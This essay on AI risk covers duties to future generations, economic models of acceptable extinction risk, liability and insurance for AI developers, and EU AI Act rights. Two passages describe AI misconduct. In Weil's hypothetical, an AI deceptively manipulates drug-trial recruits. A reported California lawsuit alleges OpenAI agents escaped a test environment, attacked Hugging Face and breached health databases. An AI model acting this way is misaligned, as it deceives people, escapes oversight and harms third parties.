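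AI raises the same puzzle. Suppose a developer releases a model that speeds up growth but leaves a hidden flaw in the software that runs power grids, and in 2150 the flaw kills thousands. It is hard to call this a transfer of risk to the victims, because these particular people would not have existed without the release. The puzzle does not arise for people already alive, including a child born this year, who will be 64 in 2090.

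Parfit responded by comparing outcomes instead of individuals. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. He compares two medical programmes, each of which would lead to 1,000 fewer children a year with a disability. One treats women during pregnancy, so it helps particular children. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit thought the two equally worthwhile. But his rule doesn't cover choices that change how many people live, including those that could lead to extinction.

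James Woodward argued in 1986 that a choice can violate people's rights even if it leaves them better off. An airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane then crashes and the refusal saves his life. The victims in 2150 might likewise have a right that the developer violated. But they might waive that right if they understood that they would not have existed without the developer's decision.

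Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, holds that people owe duties to whoever comes to occupy a certain position. On this view, a developer would owe care to the people of 2150, whoever they turn out to be, just as the builder of a school owes care to its future pupils. David Boonin instead accepts that such choices wrong nobody.

Kumar's answer fits risk transfer best, since a group such as "people living in 2150" can be worse off under one policy than another even if its members would be different people under each. It helps little with extinction, because nobody would be in that group to complain. The missing generations count as a loss only on a view that compares outcomes or includes a separate duty to keep humanity going.

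### Jonas's principle

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for such a duty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). According to Galantino, Jonas thought modern technology had enlarged the scale of human action and its reach in space and time, so human responsibility now covered the whole biosphere. His principle is to act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

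Jonas models our duty to future people on a parent's duty to a newborn, who has made no agreement and offers nothing in return. That model suits future people much better than Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk, since they cannot endanger anyone alive today. Jonas also wanted decision-makers to give a credible forecast of disaster more weight than a credible forecast of bliss. He thought people may gamble with their own lives, but never with the existence of humanity.

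Taken literally, that rule forbids any project with the slightest chance of causing extinction, which brings back the paralysis problem. It is also hard to apply when both options carry such a chance. For instance, AI might end humanity, but it might also help stop a pandemic that otherwise would.

### Discounting

Economists usually put a monetary value on distant harm and discount it. *Discounting* means giving a future harm or benefit less weight than the same one today. One reason is that later people may be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is a reason to discount their money, but not their deaths. Another reason is that they may never exist. The disputed reason is *pure time preference*, which gives welfare less weight just because it comes later.

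Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government discounted future welfare at a pure rate of 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance of extinction. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent. A hundred deaths a century from now count as about 90 deaths today at Stern's rate and about 23 at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus chose a discount rate that made his model match how people save and invest. But savers and investors are all alive today, so their behavior in markets can show how patient they are about their own money, but not what they owe to anyone else. A better argument for discounting is that with no time preference, the living might have to give up most of their income for the endless generations after them. That may justify some limit on sacrifice, but it is a weaker reason for imposing a new danger on those generations.

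### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, a society uses advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a probability *δ* that everyone dies. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. The chance of survival is e^(−*δT*), and each survivor then consumes *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) forever. The population is constant, and death has a utility of zero.

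The society should keep using the AI until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. One more year of AI brings growth of *g* but also a chance *δ* of losing something worth *v*, so it is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and extra money adds less to their lives.

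Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so their ratio, *v*, is roughly 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, and the society should continue until *v* rises from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to add 4 to *v*, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so on these assumptions it is worth accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

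With *γ* = 2, a person's welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a multiple of today's consumption. Welfare is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and never more than 7, however rich people become. *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent. The society should stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4 percent risk. With *γ* = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years. If the annual risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5, so it should never start in any of the three cases. Jones calls both annual risk figures "completely made up".

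His second model avoids them by calculating the highest single, immediate risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

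| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* = 2, average discounted welfare would be 6.5 under ordinary growth and 7 with infinite consumption. The 7.1 percent is the difference, 0.5, divided by 7. Longer lives justify far more risk because they add years of life, which extinction takes away, and the limit on how much welfare consumption can provide does not apply to them.

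### Whose welfare the model counts

In the first model, population size cancels out of the formula. The second adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so it formally includes people born later, but discounting offsets the weight they add. Jones sets the discount rate 1 percentage point above the birth rate. A planner who ignored everyone not yet born and discounted the welfare of people now living by 1 percent a year would get the same table.

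With *γ* = 2, the risk acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when Jones gives the future more weight by lowering that figure to −0.45 percent. As discounting disappears, the acceptable risk falls to zero, because an endless future is at stake.

Doubled lifespans reverse this result. The acceptable risk then rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, partly because fewer deaths at a constant birth rate make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example from Jones without such growth, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, so twice as many are alive at any time. A planner who adds up their welfare without discounting would then accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

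These results value a second century of life for one person as much as a first century for someone else, which many people would dispute. They also assume that a society must take the AI now or never. If the society could have the same cures 50 years later at a much lower risk, a planner who cared equally about all generations would wait, since 50 years is a tiny part of an endless future. Jones accepts that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk, but his model leaves this out.

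He also points out that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each living person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but in the second, some people are certain to survive and can have descendants.

### What delay costs

Delaying AI also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that not building it would deprive humanity of such benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

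Under Jones's assumptions, if AI could halve a 1 percent death rate, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 4.6 percent of people now living, or some 370 million. Almost all of that loss would fall on people alive today, because someone born after the cures arrive loses nothing by the wait.

Delaying the move from 2 to 10 percent growth by one year would leave later generations about 8 percent poorer for as long as the faster growth lasted. For people ten times as rich as people are today, with *γ* = 2, that loss is less than 0.01 on the scale where present welfare is 6. A child born into poverty in the 2030s would lose much more, which is why Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on AI. But the main effect of delay is to move a burden from future people to today's sick, who can at least object.

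### Pacing by choice

Jones takes the level of risk as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that careful developers can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

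The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

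Critics doubt that the delay will gain much time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports a forecast that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate, since the waits would add up to just 12 weeks even over six generations of models.

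A reader quoted under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how outsiders could tell a real delay from a natural gap between training runs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Even if the delay is sincere, future people depend on a company's goodwill, and republican theorists call such dependence domination. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

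The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement has over 71,000 signatures. In polling released with it, 64 percent of people agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

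The second condition, public support, would give living people a power to refuse that they now lack, but the public does not include anyone unborn. Voters who hoped for a cure might reasonably accept a risk whose harms would far outweigh its benefits for their descendants. The scientific condition protects future people better because it does not depend on what present voters stand to gain.

### What proxies have changed

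A *proxy representative* speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves. Wales created one, the Future Generations Commissioner, through its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The act directs public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work but cannot overrule them.

If the commissioner changed any decision, it was most likely the one on a motorway planned across the Gwent Levels, a coastal wetland. A planning inspector had backed the road after a public inquiry, according to Building's *First Minister Mark Drakeford's decision is the latest hit*. The commissioner at the time, Sophie Howe, had objected that it was a short-term solution and did not support the act's aims (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the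 road because of its cost and the damage to the wetland. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) quotes him as saying that he gave the environment more weight than the inspector had, and that this was enough to refuse the road even if Wales could afford it.

Drakeford could have given both reasons without the act. Clark (2019) reports in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe and the government still disagreed fundamentally later that month about what the act required. Howe may have influenced the decision, but the published reasons do not prove it.

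The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the act in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Some witnesses said that nobody had ever used the act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Others feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. It also found that the way the government funds the commissioner's office was hampering the office's reviews of public bodies.

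Court rulings have changed more, but for plaintiffs who were already alive. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on young people's complaints about a 2019 climate law. The law would have let the country use up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, leaving drastic cuts and the resulting loss of freedom for later. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court based its ruling on the complainants' own future freedom. It held that the state must also protect the environment for future generations, but that unborn people do not yet have enforceable fundamental rights.

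In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects. A judge struck down the law in 2023, and Montana's supreme court upheld that decision in December 2024. The state's constitution promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". Officials can no longer rely on that law to ignore emissions, but the ruling does not require them to refuse a permit.

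The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, adopted in September 2024, has produced no comparable result. It is not binding, and governments will not formally review their progress until the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

A case about AI would be harder to win than the climate cases. The German judges could compare planned emissions with an estimated carbon budget, but nobody has a similar measure of how much extinction risk a training run adds. Young plaintiffs could still stand in for the unborn when both face the same danger, such as extinction this century. But perhaps nobody alive today could sue over a flaw that would kill people only in 2150.

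### Proxies nobody can correct

Future people cannot correct a proxy who misrepresents them, the way a client can correct a lawyer. The Welsh committee thanked children in its focus groups for "representing the views and frustrations of future generations". Those children were describing their own lives, and nobody knows whether people born in 2090 would agree with them. Supporters of the motorway could also have claimed to speak for the future, since later generations might have welcomed the jobs. With AI, one proxy for future people could demand a pause to prevent extinction, while another could demand faster progress to find cures.

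Letting the proxy object only to losses that later people could not undo would reduce the problem, because it requires fewer guesses about what they will want. A later Welsh government can build the road that Drakeford refused, but it could not easily recreate the wetland. A later society can release a model that this one held back, but it cannot recall published weights or reverse an extinction. Someone who dies waiting for a cure also suffers an irreversible loss, but patients and their families are alive to make that case themselves.

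## Can liability and insurance return the cost to those who create the risk?

Unlike future people, people alive today can sue a company that injures them. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, compensates them and gives companies a reason to take care, but only if injured people can win their cases and the company can afford to pay.

### What a stranger has to prove

Most injury claims rest on *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only kind of liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. Under *strict liability*, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. It covers a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

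*Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, and bystanders can claim as well as buyers. The liability is only partly strict, because courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against benefits. A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with something a whole community shares, as when a factory's fumes fill a town. Governments usually bring these cases and can ask a court to make the defendant stop the harm and repair the damage.

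Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her surgeon cannot see her scans. To win a negligence suit against the model's developer, her family must first show that the developer owed her a *duty* of care. Courts usually recognise a duty not to cause physical injury, though they sometimes make exceptions when a criminal intervened. If the criminal had emptied her bank account instead, she might have had no claim, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm.

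The family must then show fault, meaning that a careful developer would have acted differently. The evidence is in the developer's files, and many of the experts who could explain it used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a jury infer the developer's carelessness from plainly wrong behaviour by the model, such as a chatbot confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. That would help some of the families now suing OpenAI, but not the patient's family if the model had only answered what looked like ordinary programming questions.

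Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The family has to show that the criminal used this model, that he would have failed without it, and that the missing precaution would have stopped him. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may have a record of what he asked, but one that published the weights has none. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing the weights can therefore leave the developer safer in court, even though it is the riskier way to release a model.

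Judges sometimes relax the rules on causation when the defendant was clearly at fault. In 1962 an American appeals court heard a case in which a captain had refused to search for a crewman lost overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours, so a search might well have failed, but the court made the shipping company pay full damages.

Product liability could spare some families from proving carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. Even if software counts as a product, product liability would not cover a stolen model or one that escaped during testing, because the developer had not sold or distributed it.

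### Losses that move by contract

Developers and deployers can agree by contract which of them will bear a loss. Suppose a start-up runs delivery robots on software it licenses for $100,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. A robot knocks down a pedestrian, and a court awards her $5 million against the start-up, which has $1 million and no insurance. The start-up can recover only $100,000 from the developer, so the pedestrian collects at most $1.1 million.

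She never signed the contract, so its cap does not stop her from suing the developer for the other $3.9 million. But she would have to prove duty, fault and causation again, this time against a company that never operated the robot.

The start-up may also have given the developer an *indemnity*, a promise to reimburse it for such claims. (Microsoft's promise to Copilot users was also an indemnity, but there the developer protected its customers.) If the start-up can afford to keep that promise, the pedestrian gets her money and the developer loses nothing. The developer then has little financial reason to fix the software, even though it is best placed to do so.

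### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The precaution prevents $80 million of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost. But a developer with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 0.8 percent of $1 billion, or $8 million, and it declines. It would need $3.75 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

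Large AI developers are worth far more than that, but much of their value depends on investors' confidence, and a disaster could destroy that value before any victim reached court. A company can also do its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full insurance. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million, and $90 million of that would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave its victims to bear.

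A government could make insurance compulsory. Suppose the firm must carry $5 billion of cover, and the insurer prices it according to the risk. The precaution then reduces the premium from $50 million to $10 million. That $40 million saving exceeds the $30 million cost, so the firm takes the precaution. The firm's own $1 billion also remains at stake, because the damage from the disaster would exceed the cover. If the disaster happened, victims would still be $4 billion short after receiving the full insurance payout and everything the firm owned.

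This solution works only if the insurer can see what the firm does. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory cover can make firms less careful when the insurer cannot see this. If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has taken the precaution, it charges $50 million either way. After paying that, the firm has $950 million left to lose, so the precaution saves it $7.6 million, less than it would save with no insurance. Insurers can easily check that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. Much of AI safety, such as watching a model closely during tests, is more like training operators.

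### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability because he thinks courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. A developer that had run those tests would probably escape liability for a scam committed with its model, even if its engineers had known the safeguards would fail.

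Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks they could treat an AI model the same way. He also doubts that jurors would sympathise with a developer that argued it could not have predicted what its own model would do.

Strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, for near misses. He imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a drug trial and manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the system has shown that it will deceive people, and a more capable one might do far worse. Weil would make the company also pay for having risked that larger disaster.

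The size of these damages depends on how many near misses happen for each disaster. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one, each near miss should carry $1 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer could pay. If there are only ten, each should carry $100 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. In an online comment, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making disasters much less likely. He would therefore award these damages only where the same precautions would reduce both.

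The US Constitution is another obstacle. Since 2003 the Supreme Court has rarely accepted punitive damages ten or more times the compensation. A near miss that did $1 million of harm could therefore support about $9 million in punitive damages, far less than the $1 billion that Weil's formula might require.

### Firms that would rather not know

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence can give a firm facing bankruptcy a better reason to be careful than strict liability does. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column, calculated from his figures, is the cost of each programme plus the firm's expected loss under strict liability.

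| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme costs the firm least. Under negligence, the firm would not be liable if it adopted a programme that the court considered reasonable. If the advanced programme met that standard, the firm would choose it, because it would cost only $50 million in total. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the firm would return to the basic one, because complying would cost $200 million and the basic programme only $60 million. Negligence does better than strict liability in this example, but it cannot get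 the firm to spend the extra $150 million on the comprehensive programme, which would prevent another $800 million of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan's more worrying argument, which applies to both kinds of liability, is that when a developer tests for a danger and finds it, it creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that it knew. Injured people can use that evidence to prove their case and seek punitive damages. They have much less evidence against a developer that never looked. This matters more for AI than for most products because AI developers employ most of the people who could discover the risks.

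Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they failed to investigate a risk or to hire independent auditors. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to ensure that developers look for dangers before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he called tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should come first because it directly addresses the central problem.

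Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on testing. If the law requires every developer to run certain tests and keep the results, none can protect itself by staying ignorant. Injured people would also have the evidence that Weil's approach needs.

### The price of useful AI

Developers worry that liability will keep useful products off the market. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $100 million to society, of which its developer earns $20 million. Despite all reasonable care, its mistakes do $30 million of harm. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for that harm, so it would lose $10 million and withdraw the chatbot, and society would lose a product with a net value of $70 million. A negligence rule would keep the chatbot on the market because a developer that took reasonable care isn't liable, but the people the chatbot injures would bear the $30 million.

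Weil replies that liability slows down a product only when the product's likely harm approaches its benefits, which is when society should want developers to be cautious. That holds only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Where it doesn't, Weil favours government subsidies. Ramakrishnan objects that no government could target them precisely enough. If a developer had to pay for every overdose, it would still have a reason to make its chatbot refuse to answer a useful question about drug doses, even if it were well subsidised.

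The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines, and in 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A similar fund could compensate the people the chatbot harms while keeping it on the market, though it would give the developer less reason to prevent mistakes. The case for leaving losses with the injured is weakest when they are strangers, who get little or nothing from the $100 million.

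*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) also responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who fears that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect, because a small firm may be unable to afford a $50 million premium. Weil proposes requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, as summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A start-up with a harmless model would then need little insurance, but regulators would have to estimate how much damage each model could do.

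### How nuclear power does it

The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also caps their liability. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. If that is not enough, Congress decides what to do. After a major release of radiation, the plant's owner must give up most of the usual legal defences, so victims do not need to prove carelessness.

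Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. An owner has no financial reason to avoid damage above the cap, and compensation after the Fukushima accident has cost several times $16 billion. He also notes that engineers know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would ensure frontier AI is safe.

But a liability cap does not necessarily leave victims worse off. After a $10 billion accident, people near a nuclear plant could recover all their losses through the industry's shared fund, while the victims of an uninsured AI developer with $1 billion could recover only a tenth, even though no law caps its liability. AI developers could set up a similar fund, which would also give each one a reason to care how safely the others work.

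### Insurers and lawmakers

Many insurers are instead moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries connected with generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an exclusion for almost any use of AI. Insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Specialist firms do sell AI cover, but in amounts far below $5 billion. If a government required that much today, developers might be unable to buy it, and the rule would then amount to a ban.

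European law is becoming more favourable to injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are divided on whether software counts as one. Anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim, even if they neither bought nor used the product, and the company cannot limit that right by contract. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

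The directive covers death, physical injury, recognised psychological illness, damaged property and lost private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone unfairly refused a loan by a bank's AI cannot claim under it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, including against deployers. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

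Some American lawmakers are trying to widen liability for AI, while others are trying to limit it. Ramakrishnan lists several attempts to widen it. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product liability principles, and a Florida bill would let children and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation from companies that run companion chatbots. California has already barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would protect developers who publish certain technical information from some lawsuits that arise when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models.

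### California's public nuisance suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A public interest law nonprofit has also sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

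The state argues that people who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments". It relies partly on a law that lets officials act against public nuisances. This law helps the state avoid several difficulties an individual would face. The state can try to stop a danger to the public without proving what each victim lost, and it can do so even though OpenAI had never sold these models.

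Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. California used it against companies that had promoted lead paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case looks more like one against a factory whose fumes drift over a town, because the alleged harm came from the company's own operations rather than its customers' actions.

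*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. If so, that is a good reason to regulate them all, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care. The case also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about investigation, because the state is using OpenAI's own count of its failures against the company, and a rival may conclude that it is safer not to count its own failures.

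### Who cannot use these remedies

California wants a court order and civil penalties, which would not compensate the people and organisations that the agents harmed. For some other harms, even a sympathetic court would not help. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that no individual could sue over misinformation that AI spread during an election. Civilians injured in an attack that military software recommended can rarely sue either, because governments are generally immune from such suits.

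Time limits exclude most future people from making claims. Under the EU directive, claims generally expire 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a flaw in a product sold today killed thousands of people in 2150, their families would have no claim under the directive, even if the developer still existed.

People in other countries can sue at home, but Weil notes that they may be unable to collect from a developer with no assets there. Many will never sue because they won't know they were harmed. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and nobody has told the patients about the break-in.

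## What legal rights do affected people have to be told, object or complain?

A job applicant rejected by hiring software usually sees only a standard letter and may never learn that software was involved. Some newer laws require companies to tell people about an AI system, explain its decisions or report its accidents. These laws differ greatly in what people can do with the information.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives individuals the strongest rights. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software that screens job applications or decides who can borrow money.

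### A job applicant in Lisbon

Suppose Ana applies for a job at a private logistics company in Lisbon. Software that the company bought from a vendor ranks 600 applications and places hers 212th. A recruiter reads only the top 50, and a week later Ana gets a rejection.

The Act first gives Ana a right to notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must tell people if it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The article sets no deadline for telling them and does not require the company to reveal Ana's score. Employers must also inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, counts recruitment software among these systems, so the company's staff representatives may learn about it before any applicant does.

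The company does not have to assess how the software might affect applicants' rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires such an assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. If Ana had applied to a public hospital, the hospital would have had to list the groups its software was likely to affect, the risks to each group and its arrangements for complaints. It would have had to send the results to the regulator, but it would not have had to send them to Ana or consult applicants. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) object that experts and companies usually run AI impact assessments and leave out what ordinary people know from experience. Everyone missed the question about slurred speech in the earlier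 stroke case because that knowledge was left out.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, Ana can also require the company to explain clearly what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company says the software marked her down for a two-year gap in her work history, and she spent those years caring for a baby, she has some initial evidence for a discrimination case. But the Act does not require the company to reconsider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Edwards and Veale for the point that even an accurate explanation means little to someone who cannot use it to contest, correct or object.

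An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may help her more. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) notes that it lets people ask for a human to step in and challenge the decision, but only if a machine made the decision alone. The company would say that its recruiter decided, but Ana could reply that no recruiter opened her application. She would have some support from the EU's Court of Justice, which held in a 2023 credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

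A company may also argue that its system is not high-risk, because the Act exempts software that does only minor tasks. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that affected people would then lose the right to an explanation. The exemption should not cover software that ranks applicants, since the Act always treats listed systems as high-risk if they profile people. Vendors that claim the exemption must still register their system in an EU database. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the short summary of their reasons from the entry, so outsiders will find it harder to spot unjustified claims.

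### What a complaint can do

If Ana thinks the company has broken the Act, she can complain to the national regulator. A union or charity can also complain, because the right belongs to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires regulators to take complaints into account, but does not guarantee an investigation.

If the vendor also built the general-purpose model inside its software, she may have to complain twice, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor and the national regulator supervises the employer. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* asks for her name and gives her a reference number, and the Commission promises to tell her if the matter is outside the Office's remit. A company under investigation can see the Office's file, and the Office must send it preliminary findings before ruling against it. The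 European Union gave complainants no similar rights in the 2026 amendments.

| Article | What it gives Ana | Who else it covers | Can she stop the system? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26, notice | Word that the software assessed her | Anyone a listed high-risk system helps to judge | No; the deployer must suspend a system it has reason to think dangerous | 2 December 2027 |
| 27, impact assessment | Nothing from a private logistics company | People dealing with public services, lenders and some insurers, indirectly | No | 2 December 2027 |
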